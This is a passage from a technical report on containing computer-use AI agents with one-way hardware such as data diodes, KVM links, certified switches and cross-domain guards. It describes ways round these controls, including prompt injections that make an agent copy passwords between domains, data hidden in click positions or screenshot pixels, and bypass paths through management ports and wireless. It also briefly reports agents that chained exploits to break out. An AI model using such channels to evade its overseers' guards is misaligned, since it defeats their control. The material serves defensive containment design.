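| pydiode | Everything sent twice, full speed | 100% | 2.35 s |

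Netcat's time includes a one-second wait after the last packet. Of the reliable configurations, lidi's was the fastest. The minimal program took 52% longer than lidi and pydiode 46% longer, though both were faster than UDPcast. On the Macs, pydiode took only 1.65 seconds, without sending anything twice.

Speed may not be the best reason to choose particular diode software. Lidi depends on 887,355 lines of third-party code, whereas pydiode has 1,887 lines and needs only Python's standard library. The receiving program handles whatever comes through the diode, so an attacker could still exploit flaws in its code, and a short program is easier to check for them. Lidi's error correction may also infringe Qualcomm patents.

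The study makes a good case that cheap hardware can carry data reliably, but 10,000 consecutive successes could still occur with a failure rate of about 0.03%. Story and den Besten tested only two kinds of computer, and in long runs the Mac minis crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. They also could not compare their diode with commercial ones, because vendors publish no reliability figures. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, according to the sources they cite, which date from 2012 to 2023. That price usually includes the vendor's software and support, and sometimes a certificate.

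### What a buyer has to trust

However many transfers succeed, they do not show that a return path is absent. A buyer needs other evidence.

A person can follow every fibre by eye in the $70 build, but a closed box is harder to check. Waterfall Security warns that when the circuits that send and receive light share a circuit board, a hidden electrical route between them could carry data backwards. The Fort Fox diode also carries its signal electrically between its two ports, so its buyers rely on someone else's inspection of the inside.

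That examination follows the Common Criteria, an international standard under which a developer states exactly what a product does and an independent laboratory checks it. The product receives an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which measures how thorough the check was. Fort Fox has level 7 with some additions, usually written EAL7+. This level requires a formal model of the security policy and independent testing of the whole product. The policy has only two rules, that information may flow from the sending side to the receiving side and that none may flow back. It covers neither the proxies nor the content of the data. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, which makes another EAL7+ diode, likewise says that its certificate applies to the hardware platform.

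Certificates also have limited recognition abroad. The one TÜV Rheinland issued for Fort Fox is mutually recognized only up to level 2 under the worldwide agreement and level 4 under a second agreement, SOGIS. Governments set their own requirements too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) specifies an evaluated diode for any one-way gateway between two networks, and a more demanding evaluation if either network is SECRET or TOP SECRET.

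Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh list three conditions without which Fort Fox's guarantee does not hold.

- The two networks have no connection other than Fort Fox diodes, all pointing the same way.
- The owner protects the device physically to the standard of the stricter network, including during storage and transport.
- Nobody on the receiving network can control the device's power supply, since switching it on and off could send a signal backwards.

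The first condition is the easiest to break. Story and den Besten broke it to automate their trials, joining the two PCs with an ordinary network cable and connecting both to the campus network. This did not affect their measurements of packet loss, but a system left wired like that would have no one-way protection. Wi-Fi or Bluetooth on both computers could also bypass the diode, and an inspector would have no cable to notice.

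Management ports are a less obvious route around the diode. Administrators need access to the proxies to configure them and read their logs, and if they manage both proxies from one network, that network connects the two sides. ANSSI therefore calls for separate management networks, with the one on the critical side physically separate from the network used for daily work. It also assumes that an attacker may corrupt a proxy's firmware or take over an administrator's account. Such an attacker could stop or falsify the data but could not reverse the diode. The Australian Signals Directorate wants gateways tested after every configuration change and at least every six months.

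ANSSI's list of assumptions also includes a very simple one, that somebody has installed the diode the right way round.

### Gateways and "bidirectional diodes"

Product names are a poor guide to what a device does. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *unidirectional gateway* in its glossary as one-way hardware combined with software that copies databases and imitates servers. But in its *Data Diode* entry, which comes from the same publication, NIST treats the two terms as synonyms.

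Vendors define "data diode" and "unidirectional gateway" to suit what they sell. Waterfall Security, which sells gateways, presents them as diodes with better software. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), which sells diodes, wrote that "unidirectional gateway" was a name for products that fail to meet the certification standards for diodes and use technology designed for two-way communication. Both companies agree that some products sold as gateways lack proper one-way hardware, so a buyer has to ask what physically stops data from returning.

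Some products sold as data diodes have no hardware that enforces one direction. Airbus' *Security at the highest level* (2025) advertises a "software data diode" that relies on a microkernel, a very small operating system that keeps its parts strictly separate. It has a Common Criteria certificate at EAL5+ and approval for use with material up to NATO SECRET. Unlike an optical diode, it reports to the sender whether a transfer succeeded. This is convenient, but if the report depends on what happened at the receiving end, some information has travelled backwards. The amount may be tiny, and a small, carefully evaluated program is much safer than a typical firewall, but it still relies on code to enforce the direction.

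A "bidirectional diode" might be two one-way links pointing in opposite directions. Each is a real diode, but together they let requests go out through one and answers return through the other. Fort Fox's certificate does not cover this arrangement because its first condition requires every diode to point the same way. Chan and Zhou think it highly uncertain whether a diode with an added reverse channel keeps its advantages over a firewall.

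The NCSC calls using a diode in each direction an "anti-pattern" (a design to avoid) when software on the trusted side processes the untrusted data and coordinates the two flows. It wants hardware to check the structure of incoming data before that software processes it, which is the job of a cross-domain solution.

| Product | What it can promise | What it cannot promise |
|---|---|---|
| Pure data diode | No data returns through the device, whatever software runs on either side. | That the data arrives, or that it is harmless. |
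| Unidirectional gateway with one-way hardware | The same, with usable copies of databases and servers on the receiving side. | That its proxies have no exploitable flaws. |
| Software data diode | One-way flow as long as its code is correct, and confirmation of delivery. | A direction that does not depend on software. |
| Two diodes in opposite directions | Each link carries data only one way. | That an attacker on one side gets no answer from the other. |

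A computer-use agent needs data to flow both ways, so its designer loses a single diode's guarantee of one-way flow. The designer can still restrict each link separately, for example by letting only keystrokes and mouse movements through one and only a video signal through the other.

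## How an agent operates a computer through keyboard, video and mouse hardware

A KVM link already separates the two directions of an agent's traffic, with the picture on a display cable and the input on a USB cable. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University that connects an agent this way using three parts, for less than $30 in total.

### One click through the hardware

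Bigham used a Mac laptop as the control machine. Suppose its agent has to click a Save button on the target machine.

1. The target sends its picture out through an HDMI cable, as it would to a monitor. An HDMI-to-USB converter receives the signal, and the control machine saves one frame as an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels.
2. The control machine gives the image to the model, which replies with an action and a position, such as a left click at column 900, row 600.
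3. The control machine writes the action as a short line of text and sends it through a USB-to-serial bridge, a $6 adapter for a simple two-wire connection.
4. A $4 microcontroller, the Raspberry Pi Pico, reads the line and turns it into mouse movements and a button press in the HID format.
5. The target receives these from what looks like an ordinary USB mouse. Its operating system moves the pointer and clicks, as it would for a person.

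The microcontroller is necessary because the USB chips in most computers can receive HID input but cannot send it. Its program pauses for about a tenth of a second between commands because the targets mishandled commands that arrived faster than a person could give them.

A mouse reports how far it has moved, not where the pointer is, and each operating system scales and accelerates the movement differently. HIDAgent therefore calibrates itself when someone first connects it, so that it can reach the right pixel. It moves the pointer up and to the left until it stops in the corner of the screen, which gives a known starting point. It then moves the pointer to two positions 100 units apart on a horizontal line and compares a screenshot from each. Other things on the screen, such as the second hand of a clock, may change in the meantime, so the program looks only for changes along the direction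 of the movement.

If the pointer moves 150 pixels for those 100 units, each unit moves it 1.5 pixels, and reaching column 900 from the left edge takes 600 units. HIDAgent sends them as 60 steps of 10 units each, because one long movement would trigger the operating system's pointer acceleration and overshoot.

Another open-source controller, *serial-hid-kvm*, costs about $15 in parts and is intended for users that include AI agents. Its input chip can send absolute positions, as a touchscreen does, so it doesn't need this calibration.

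### What Bigham built and found

Bigham built five prototypes to show what the toolkit makes possible.

- A general computer-use agent, in two versions. One uses Claude. The other runs entirely on the control machine, with a program called Omniparser to find the buttons and text in each screenshot and Google's Gemma model to choose the action.
- A data collector that clicks at random and saves every new screen it reaches, as training material for other models.
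- A screen reader for blind users that rebuilds the target's screen as an accessible web page on the control machine and sends the user's clicks back.
- An agent that moves between devices. It looked up on a laptop how to turn on an iPhone's high-contrast mode, and after someone had moved the cable to the phone, it could change the setting there.
- A helper that answers questions about the current screen, such as what a flight costs in US dollars.

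Bigham informally tested both versions of the general agent on Android, iOS, macOS and Windows, with tasks such as opening a new note with a given title. Both completed some of the steps, and Claude did substantially better. On large desktop screens, both often failed to locate items accurately, even after Bigham shrank the image to under 1,000 pixels in each dimension, as Anthropic advises. They did better on phones, although on Android they had to search for the right application because no keyboard shortcut opens one by name. They also made mistakes about the platform, such as trying to open Firefox on an iPhone, but made fewer when prompted to identify the system they were looking at.

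Bigham gives no success rates, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are a poor guide to how accurate an agent would be today. They are better evidence for the hardware, which worked with four operating systems without new software on any of them. The iPhone needed two accessibility settings, and Android showed a permission prompt for screen sharing.

The choice of agent version also matters for containment, because the Claude version needs a control machine with an internet connection, while the weaker, local version could run on one with no network.

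### What separate machines gain

Because the agent's software runs on another computer, malware on the target has no agent program to tamper with and no stored account key to steal. The two machines also share no kernel or hypervisor that malware could escape through. To get from the target to the control machine, an attacker has to go through the video converter, the microcontroller or the software that reads the screenshots.

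HIDAgent can log every screenshot, with a mark where the agent clicked and the text of the command. The log is stored on the control machine, so malware on the target cannot edit it.

With this separation, the target cannot tell the agent from a person. *serial-hid-kvm* advertises input "indistinguishable from a real keyboard". The owner therefore cannot approve applications one at a time, as Cowork users can. Bigham points out that the agent still has to enter passwords and that Macs ask permission before accepting a new keyboard. But the agent could also operate computers whose owners forbid automation, such as school-issued laptops.

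A keyboard also works before the operating system starts, so the agent can access the firmware settings that decide what the computer boots from. Software inside a container cannot access them. An owner can protect these settings with a password.

The separation does not restrict the target's own connections. If the target is on the internet, an agent with a keyboard can use the target to attack other systems, as a person at the desk could. The owner has to cut or restrict the target's network access separately.

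An agent that works by writing scripts, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, would have to type each script into the target computer and could read the results only from the screen.

### Why many remote KVM products are not input-only

In an input-only link, the USB cable presents only a keyboard and a mouse to the target and carries no data back to the control machine. The video cable carries only the picture out of the target. Few products work this way, because most are designed for administrators who want to repair a distant computer without visiting it.

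*I tested every IP KVM in my Homelab* (Geerling, 2026) reviews more than a dozen such devices, which cost between $25 and about $400. Most are IP KVMs, small computers that plug into the target's display and USB ports and make the target available over a network. Unlike ordinary remote-desktop software, they work even when the target has crashed. Several of their extra features would defeat an input-only link.

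Storage is the most serious concern. GL-iNet's Comet Pro has 32 gigabytes of storage for disk images that the target computer can boot from. Such an image appears to the target as a USB drive on the same cable as the keyboard, and it can deliver in seconds a program that would take days to type. If the target can also write to the drive, it can use the drive to send data back.

Some devices have their own network connections. The Comet Pro has Wi-Fi, the PiKVM v4 Plus has a slot for a mobile modem, and Openterface's KVM-GO has Bluetooth. Any of these could connect the device to the outside, bypassing whatever guards the control machine. PiKVM also carries sound in both directions. Sipeed's NanoKVM Cube contains a microphone because the company used a development board that already had one.

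A clipboard feature is harmless if it "pastes" by typing the text as keystrokes, because it sends only what the keyboard could already send. A clipboard that stays synchronised between the two computers is riskier because it needs software on the target and carries data both ways.

The $25 DezKVM-Go comes closer to what containment requires because it plugs directly into a second computer and has no network connection of its own. Even simple designs need checking. For example, *serial-hid-kvm* automatically streams the target's sound if the video converter supports it, and it can accept commands over a network without a password or encryption. The network feature is off by default and, when on, accepts only local connections unless someone changes the setting.

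HIDAgent is not quite input-only, because the microcontroller sends a short reply to the control machine after each command. A serial connection has a separate wire for each direction, so a builder could leave the return wire unconnected and change the software not to wait for a reply. The agent would lose little, because the reply shows only that the microcontroller sent the command, while the next screenshot shows whether the target reacted. The microcontroller also runs CircuitPython, a small version of Python. Boards running it normally appear to a computer as a USB drive as well as a keyboard, so the builder would have to switch the drive off.

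Using a device that lacks an unwanted feature is safer than turning the feature off in software, because a setting can be wrong without anyone noticing, as happened in the Irregular tests. Geerling advises treating any of these products as an open door into the network and links to a report of serious vulnerabilities in some of them.

### Lines that carry data the wrong way

Even a plain keyboard or monitor both sends data to the computer and receives data from it. The computer sends signals to the keyboard to turn on its status lights, and the monitor sends its resolution to the computer. An HDMI cable can carry commands, sound and a network connection as well as the picture.

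Makers of secure KVM switches have worked on this problem for years. These switches let one person use a single keyboard, mouse and monitor with several computers, perhaps one on a secret network and one on the internet, without letting data pass between the computers. The main requirements come from the *Protection Profile for Peripheral Sharing Device* of the US National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a government programme for evaluating commercial security products. Version 4.0 of the profile dates from July 2019 and is still in use. The Communications Security Establishment's *Certified products*, a Canadian government list, includes Belkin switches certified under that version on 24 April 2026.

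The profile covers the device as a whole, and a separate module covers each type of equipment that plugs into it. The table combines the rules in NIAP's *PP-Module for Keyboard/Mouse Devices* and *PP-Module for Video/Display Devices* (both 2019). In an agent's link, the control machine's hardware serves as the keyboard and monitor, and the target is the computer.

| Line | Normal purpose | Direction in an agent's link | Rule for a certified switch |
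|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard status lights | Show whether Caps Lock, Num Lock or Scroll Lock is on | From the target | The switch may show them itself but must not pass them to the keyboard. |
| USB negotiation | Settles how a newly connected device will communicate and draw power | Both ways | The computer deals only with a keyboard and mouse that the switch imitates. |
| Display identification data (EDID) | Gives the monitor's name and the resolutions it supports | To the target | The switch reads it once at start-up and blocks attempts by the computer to write to it. |
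| Hot-plug signal | Shows that a monitor is connected | To the target | Allowed |
| HDMI and monitor control commands (CEC, MCCS) | Turn equipment on or change settings such as brightness | Both ways | Blocked |
| HDMI Ethernet (HEC) | Carries a network connection in the video cable | Both ways | Blocked |
| Audio return channel (ARC) | Sends sound back from the display | To the target | Blocked |
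| Copy protection (HDCP) | Exchanges keys before protected video can play | Both ways | Blocked |
| Sound that accompanies the picture | Plays through the monitor's speakers | From the target | Allowed, because the module counts it as video data |

USB is the hardest of these to make one-way, because the computer starts every exchange and the keyboard has to answer. NIAP's solution is emulation, in which one part of the switch behaves like a computer and reads the real keyboard, while another part behaves like a keyboard and sends the same keys to the real computer. Data may flow between the two parts only towards the computer, so anything the computer sends to the emulated keyboard stops inside the switch.

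The video module also requires the switch to convert DisplayPort, an alternative to HDMI, to HDMI internally, even if the switch converts the signal back for the monitor. A few exchanges remain in every case. The switch still passes EDID to the computer, so the control side of an agent's link can send the target a small amount of data each time the switch restarts.

### What a certified switch does and does not guarantee

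The base profile adds rules for the device as a whole. It must have no wireless interface and no undocumented connectors. No data may pass through it while it is off or after it has detected a fault. Its firmware must be inaccessible from outside, and its case must show if someone has tampered with it. It must also reject any equipment the modules do not allow. Evaluators test this by plugging in a USB storage device, before and after turning the switch on, and checking that the computer never detects it. The keyboard module also prohibits cameras, printers and wireless adapters on the ports it covers.

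NIAP's ban on keyboard shortcuts for switching computers is especially useful for containing agents. Many ordinary KVM switches have these shortcuts, which would let an agent choose which computer it controls. NIAP instead requires a deliberate action, such as pressing a button on the switch.

The profile also covers isolators, which give the same protection to a single computer. A builder could place one between HIDAgent and the target, where the microcontroller would count as a keyboard and the video converter as a monitor. The profile defines a user as a person or "a process or mechanism acting on behalf of a person", which would include an AI agent. But it also assumes that users are trustworthy and follow the instructions, which is not true of an agent compromised by a prompt injection.

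NIAP concedes that refusing unauthorised equipment cannot stop a malicious device that belongs to the HID class. This matters little in an office, where keyboards are rarely malicious. But when an agent sends the keystrokes, harmful ones are among the main dangers, and a certified switch would deliver them all.

The guarantee of one-way flow is also weaker than a data diode's. The base profile lets a manufacturer enforce the rules with any combination of hardware, software and firmware, so a certificate does not prove that the one-way path is physical. Evaluators receive a description of how the switch isolates its ports, including which parts depend on firmware, and a buyer should ask for the same information.

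The required depth of evaluation is also modest. Sweden's defence procurement agency, Försvarets materielverk, certified a set of these requirements in November 2024 at assurance level 1 with a few additions, as its *PP-Configuration for Peripheral Sharing Device, Keyboard/Mouse Devices, User Authentication Devices* records. The Fort Fox diode has level 7. These levels somewhat overstate the difference in scrutiny, since NIAP prescribes detailed tests for secure switches, but a secure switch has not had the formal analysis that a level 7 diode has.

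### How much each path can carry

With the extra lines closed, the picture and the keystrokes remain, and their capacities are very different. A full HD screen has 1920 × 1080 pixels. At 24 bits per pixel and 60 frames per second, the target sends

$$1920 \times 1080 \times 24 \times 60 \approx 3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits per second},$$

or about 3 Gbit/s. A standard keyboard report has eight bytes, with one for keys such as Shift, one in reserve and six for the other keys that are down. A microcontroller like HIDAgent's can send at most 1,000 reports a second, which gives

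$$8 \times 8 \times 1000 = 64{,}000\ \text{bits per second}.$$

A mouse can add a similar amount. Ordinary typing carries much less. A character chosen from the 95 printable ones carries at most $\log_2 95 \approx 6.6$ bits, so typing ten characters a second carries at most about 66 bits per second. By default, *serial-hid-kvm* waits 20 milliseconds between keystrokes, which limits it to 50 characters, or about 330 bits, per second.

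| Path | Raw rate | Time to carry one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Video from the target | 3 Gbit/s | 3 milliseconds |
| Keyboard to the target, maximum report rate | 64 kbit/s | 2 minutes |
| Keyboard at the default speed of *serial-hid-kvm* | 330 bit/s | 7 hours |
| Keyboard at ten characters a second | 66 bit/s | 34 hours |

The video path can carry about 47,000 times as much data per second as the fastest keyboard path. This ratio compares the maximum raw data rates, and a sender trying to hide data in a normal-looking screen would send data more slowly.

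The keyboard connection is so slow that moving large files from the control machine to the target is difficult. If a developer runs a model on its own premises and the weights fill one terabyte, sending them through the keyboard connection would take nearly four years at the maximum rate. This protection depends on the cable carrying only keystrokes and mouse movements, and would be lost if the control machine could also emulate a USB drive.

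The target's secrets have no such protection, because anything the target can display can reach the control machine. Even one screenshot every five seconds carries 10 Mbit/s, over 150 times the keyboard's maximum, because an uncompressed frame holds about 50 million bits. The HDMI converter also receives all 60 frames a second, and only software on the control machine limits how many are kept.

A slow keyboard also doesn't prevent much of the damage an agent could do on the target. A command that deletes a folder may be only 20 characters long, or about 130 bits, and takes two seconds to type at ten characters a second. Any rate limit strict enough to block that command would also stop the agent from typing a sentence.

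## How cross-domain solutions inspect what crosses a boundary

A certified KVM switch delivers harmful and harmless keystrokes alike, because it doesn't examine what they will do. Armed forces and intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they connect two networks, and they use cross-domain solutions to control the content as well as the direction of the data that passes between them. A domain is a system, or a group of systems, under one security policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts an organisation's OFFICIAL and SECRET networks as separate domains, and does the same for the SECRET networks of two different organisations.

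### Transferring files and operating a distant computer

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) describes how the US Department of Defense classifies these systems. A transfer solution moves files or messages between domains, in one direction or both, and filters them to remove malicious content and prevent leaks. An access solution lets someone on a more secret network operate a computer on a less secret one. It sends keyboard and mouse data down to that computer and video back up, without moving any files. Access solutions are the most common type in use.

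Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* advertises a product that lets only authorised keyboard and mouse commands leave the secure network and only verified bitmaps, which are pictures stored as a plain list of pixel colours, enter it. A computer-use agent needs almost exactly this traffic. It could use this arrangement with little change if the control machine replaces the secure workstation and the target is an ordinary computer on the internet.

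The opposite case is harder. If the agent operates a payroll computer that holds salary data, and the control machine needs the internet to reach the model, then the target is the more secret side and its screen images travel to the less secret control machine. An access solution is designed to prevent that flow. The owner would have to inspect every image before it left, as a transfer solution does with files, or run the model on a control machine with no internet connection.

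Both kinds of solution differ from a firewall, which usually connects networks at the same level of secrecy. Adam notes that a cross-domain solution allows only a few services, such as email or file transfer, and never forwards network packets from one side to the other.

### One file through a transfer

Suppose an employee wants to send a PDF report from an office network to a secret one. Designs differ in where they put the one-way link, but a thorough transfer could work as follows.

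1. The office computer uploads the file to the first machine of the transfer system. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* calls this machine the catcher. It completes the connection, extracts the file and passes on nothing else. This is a protocol break, and it stops any attack that relies on the connection itself, such as a malformed packet.
2. A program reads the PDF and writes a description of its contents in a much simpler format, with the text as plain characters and the pictures as plain pixels. The system then deletes the original.
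3. A data diode carries the description towards the secret network.
4. A separate checker compares the description with a schema, a written definition of which fields may appear, in what order, and with what values. It rejects anything that does not match.
5. Another program builds a new PDF from the description. A second machine, Nexor's "thrower", opens its own connection to the secret network and delivers the new file.

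The security company Everfox sells this kind of rebuilding under the name "content disarm and reconstruction". A virus scanner looks for signs of known attacks and lets the original file through if it finds none. Rebuilding never delivers the original, so it removes malware hidden in the structure of the PDF even if nobody has seen that malware before.

The order matters because step 2 is the most dangerous. PDF is a complicated format, so a program that reads it probably has flaws. The designer should assume that a malicious file will sometimes take over that program and make it write whatever the attacker wants. The checker therefore has to run after step 2 and treat the description as untrusted. If the check came before step 2, or after the PDF was rebuilt, the checker would have to read a PDF itself and would need the same complicated code.

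The steps must also be independent. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* recommends building each function separately, so that one compromised component does not defeat the rest, and making each one impossible to bypass. For example, if the programs in steps 2 and 4 shared a software library, one flaw in it might defeat both. Nexor warns that an attacker who breaks into the catcher can alter the file or try to attack the thrower from there. With a diode between them, the attacker gets no reply from the thrower and cannot tell whether an attempt worked.

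Some files have no simple equivalent. OPSWAT, another security company, lists disk images, installers and firmware among the formats that are difficult or impossible to inspect, and describes an isolated area where staff can examine them. An agent's target machine will need software updates in these formats.

### What official guidance requires

In the United States, the National Security Agency sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions through a programme called Raise the Bar. The programme covers every solution that protects US classified information and every one sold for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The detailed standards are on a restricted government network. According to Adam, version 4.1 was in use in February 2024 and the agency revises the programme every year, so a later version may well be in use now.

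Testing is much of the burden. The Department of Defense may install only products on the agency's approved list, and changes to a product must go through an official laboratory assessment. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, an announcement from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, mentions months of such assessment before the laboratory's transfer system joined the list. Adam expects a completely new system to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars, but thinks an existing product with new rules will meet most needs. An agent's clicks might be simple enough for such a product. A private company protecting its own systems doesn't need the approval, but without it must judge the product for itself.

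Britain is changing its approach to importing data safely. The National Cyber Security Centre's older pattern resembles the PDF example. As Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises it, software converts a complex file into a simple type, and hardware then verifies the result's syntax and semantics. The syntax check covers the form of the data, such as whether a date is written as eight digits, while the semantic check covers whether the values make sense and would reject 31 February.

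The NCSC (2026) announced new guidance on 21 April. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the centre is withdrawing its import and export patterns and will replace them over time. The new guidance describes a pipeline, a sequence of functions that each add some confidence in the data. It covers video and requests to services in other domains as well as documents. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) states that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate risk.

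The NCSC wrote this guidance for organisations that expect targeted attacks and would be badly harmed by one. It assumes that attackers can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and chain several attacks together. OpenAI's agents did both in July when they got through the package server and into Hugging Face, so a laboratory that tests such agents has good reason to follow the guidance.

Australia's rules rely more on human reviewers. In its September 2025 security manual, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) requires data imported by hand to be scanned for malicious and active content, and anything that fails to be quarantined until a reviewer decides what to do with it. Before data leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system, a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, should review and authorise it. This is practical for a few documents a day, but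 an agent that needs a new screenshot every few seconds would overwhelm the reviewer, who would probably start approving almost everything, as users of Claude Code did.

### The Starlight Interactive Link

Australia's defence research organisation, now called DST Group, developed an access solution called Starlight. Mark Anderson was its principal inventor in 1992, according to DST Group's *Starlight*. *Starlight* (Anderson, North and colleagues, 1996) presents the system's Interactive Link as an add-on for ordinary workstations on classified networks. The link let a user have a secret window and an internet window on the same screen, even though the windowing software was untrusted.

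The patent *Method and means for interconnecting different security level networks* describes a small switch that lets a user type to a secret network or a less secret one from the same keyboard. The keyboard plugs into the switch instead of the workstation, and the switch normally passes every keystroke to the secret side. When the user moves the pointer into the internet window, the workstation requests a change and a lamp on the switch starts to flash. The user then presses a button on the switch, after which the lamp stays on and keystrokes go to the less secret network. The window's picture comes back to the workstation through a data diode. When the pointer leaves the window, the switch returns to the secret side and the lamp goes out.

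The button is there because the workstation may contain malware, which could otherwise request the change while the user was typing something secret. The only data that can leave is what the user types while the lamp is on.

Windowed programs, like TCP, need replies from the other end, but the diode blocked all replies from the secret workstation's display to a program on the less secret network. The inventors therefore put an imitation display on the less secret side. It received the same input and drawing commands as the real display and sent the program the replies it needed.

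DST Group counted more than 4,500 of these devices in daily use by October 2002. In 2005 the Interactive Link received a Common Criteria certificate at level 7, for which DST Group supplied mathematical proofs that the design met its security goals. However, Route Fifty's *Network security's one-way data street* (2005), a magazine's laboratory test, gives level 7 only for the diode and level 5+ for the keyboard switch. The evidence was therefore stronger for the diode, which carried pictures in, than for the switch, which was the only path by which secrets could leave.

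The testers found no security holes, but they described one possible leak. Keyboards have a small memory, so a few characters meant for the secret network might reach the other network when the switch changed over. The testers could not make this happen, and the patent already recommended clearing the keyboard's memory before switching. They also noticed some lag when moving icons. The diode cost $30,000, and each PC needed a $500 switch.

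A more basic limit is that the inventors assumed the operator could be trusted. They acknowledged that a user with both networks on one screen had more opportunity to pass secrets between them, by accident or on purpose, and suggested keeping a tamper-proof record of everything the switch sent out.

Starlight was safe against malware on the workstation because a person typed the keystrokes on a keyboard that the workstation did not control. A computer-use agent's keystrokes come from software on the control machine. If malware takes over that machine, or a prompt injection takes over the agent, the switch will pass on whatever the compromised machine or agent types. A person could still press the button at the start of a session, but that would approve everything the agent typed until the session ended.

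### The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor

*The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray, 2016) describes a device that combines the displays of physically separate computers on one screen without a network connection to any of them. Each computer connects to the compositor only by a display cable and a USB cable (DST Group factsheet, *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*). Video travels from the computer to the compositor, and keyboard and mouse input travels from the compositor to the computer. HIDAgent splits an agent's traffic between cables in the same way.

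Software on each computer encodes the position and size of its windows in the video picture. The compositor reads this information, cuts out the windows and shows them together on one monitor. It adds a coloured border to each window to show which computer the window came from. The computers cannot forge the border because the compositor adds it after their pictures arrive. According to the patent, *Cross domain desktop compositor* (2020), each keystroke or mouse movement goes to only one computer.

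The usual alternative was to run a virtual machine for each network on a single PC. Trustworthy Systems' *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* objects that this relies on millions of lines of unverified code and that programs sharing a processor can signal to each other through timing. Beaumont and colleagues' first design required no trusted software. A later version directed the input with software running on seL4, a very small operating system core mathematically proven to behave as specified. That proof does not cover the programs running on seL4. DST Group's factsheet lists verification of the compositor's own code as a feasibility study, and researchers on the project published methods for such proofs between 2018 and 2021.

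The compositor has had less formal evaluation than Starlight, and neither the factsheet nor the project page lists a Common Criteria certificate. In a study of the compositor's users recorded by CPS-VO, 19 of 21 participants behaved securely, even when that took more effort than behaving insecurely. However, the study did not test attempts to deceive users, which an agent reading web pages will face.

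The display cable is also less strictly one-way than the factsheet suggests, because the monitor sends back signals such as its identification data. The patent calls for a diode function on each video input. The NCSC considers these connections risky enough that in April 2026 it introduced SilentGlass, a small device that blocks unexpected or malicious HDMI and DisplayPort connections.

An agent that took the user's place could see every window on the combined screen. A prompt injection in the internet window could tell the agent to read a password from the secret window and type it into a web form. A correctly working compositor would allow this, because the password would reach the internet computer as ordinary input. The compositor keeps the computers apart, but it can't stop the user from carrying information between them. An agent should therefore have access to only one domain at a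 time, which also removes most of the reason for using a compositor.

### What a checker can establish about an agent's traffic

A guard works best when its designer can list everything that may legitimately pass. An agent's traffic only partly meets this condition.

| Traffic | What a guard can check | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format message | Every field has a permitted value | Whether the sender has a good reason for sending it |
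| Click | The position is on the screen and the rate is normal | What the click will do |
| Typed text | Its length, characters and forbidden words | What the text means to its reader |
| Source code | It follows the grammar of the programming language | What the program will do in every case |
| Screen image | Its dimensions and number of pixels | What it shows, or whether it contains hidden data |

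The format of a click is close to ideal for a guard to check. A full HD screen has 1920 × 1080 = 2,073,600 possible click positions, and a small circuit could reject any other value. But the guard would have to interpret the screen to judge what a click will do, and that needs the kind of large, fallible program that a guard is supposed to avoid.

A click's position can also carry hidden data. A 1920 × 1080 screen has 2,073,600 possible positions, so each click can carry about 21 bits, and a 256-bit encryption key would fit in 13 clicks. The guard could reduce this by moving every click to the centre of the 40-pixel square it falls in. That leaves 48 × 27 = 1,296 positions, or about 10 bits per click, and the same key would take 25 clicks. However, the agent would then miss many small buttons.

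Text gives an agent more freedom. A guard can limit a message to 100 printable characters, but those can still carry about 660 bits, and a polite sentence may be a prompt injection for the next model that reads it. An agent can get around a list of forbidden words by rephrasing. If it could only choose from 1,000 approved phrases, each choice would carry about 10 bits and a person could review every phrase in advance, but the agent could no longer write free-form text such as emails.

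It is mathematically impossible for a checker to inspect the source code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether the program will do something forbidden. A guard can reject programs that use certain functions, but it will then block some harmless programs and may miss harmful ones that reach the same result another way. This is a particular problem for agents that work by writing scripts.

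Screen images are the hardest to restrict. Converting them to bitmaps helps protect the control machine by removing scripts and complicated structure that could be used to attack it. But every arrangement of pixels is a valid bitmap, so checking the format doesn't exclude any picture. A full HD image has about 6.2 million colour values. If a sender hides one bit in each, by a change too slight for a person to see, one screenshot carries nearly 800 kilobytes of hidden data. A guard can destroy much of this data by reducing the number of shades, and the data is useless unless somebody on the receiving side extracts it. If the target displays a password or a prompt injection as readable text, though, any image clear enough for the agent to work from will still deliver it.

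Official guidance so far contains little about agents as users of cross-domain solutions. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC cites AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses as one of the threats behind its new guidance, but the NCSC's introduction and the NSA's public page do not mention agents.

Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system outside a factory sends instructions to the control network inside. If an instruction sets a drum's temperature to 352 °C, a guard needs detailed information about the process to check whether that is safe. Waterfall Security proposes that the AI instead send a simple XML file requesting a temperature 73% of the way through the permitted range. The guard then only has to check that the file matches its schema, because the factory's own system sets the range and every valid request falls inside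 it.

The same idea would work for an agent with a narrow job. A payroll program could accept a message that names an employee and a pay grade, and look up the salary itself. The agent could still choose the wrong employee, but it could not invent a salary or open another program. Someone would have to build such an interface for every task, and the agent would no longer be operating the computer through its screen.

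## Four ways to place one-way links around an agent

The position and direction of a one-way link determine what it protects. A designer can put one-way hardware between the agent and its target, around both of them, between a protected network and the agent, or between the agent and its logs. The table compares these four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What crosses | What it protects | What the agent can still do | Single failure that defeats it |
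|---|---|---|---|---|
| Un-networked target, operated over a KVM link | Keystrokes and mouse movements to the target, the picture back | Outside systems, from anything that happens on the target | Read, change or delete anything on the target | Someone connects the target to a network |
| Sealed enclave holding both agent and target | Approved data in, nothing out | Outside systems, and secrets inside the enclave | Attack or damage anything in the enclave | A return path, such as an extra cable for collecting results |
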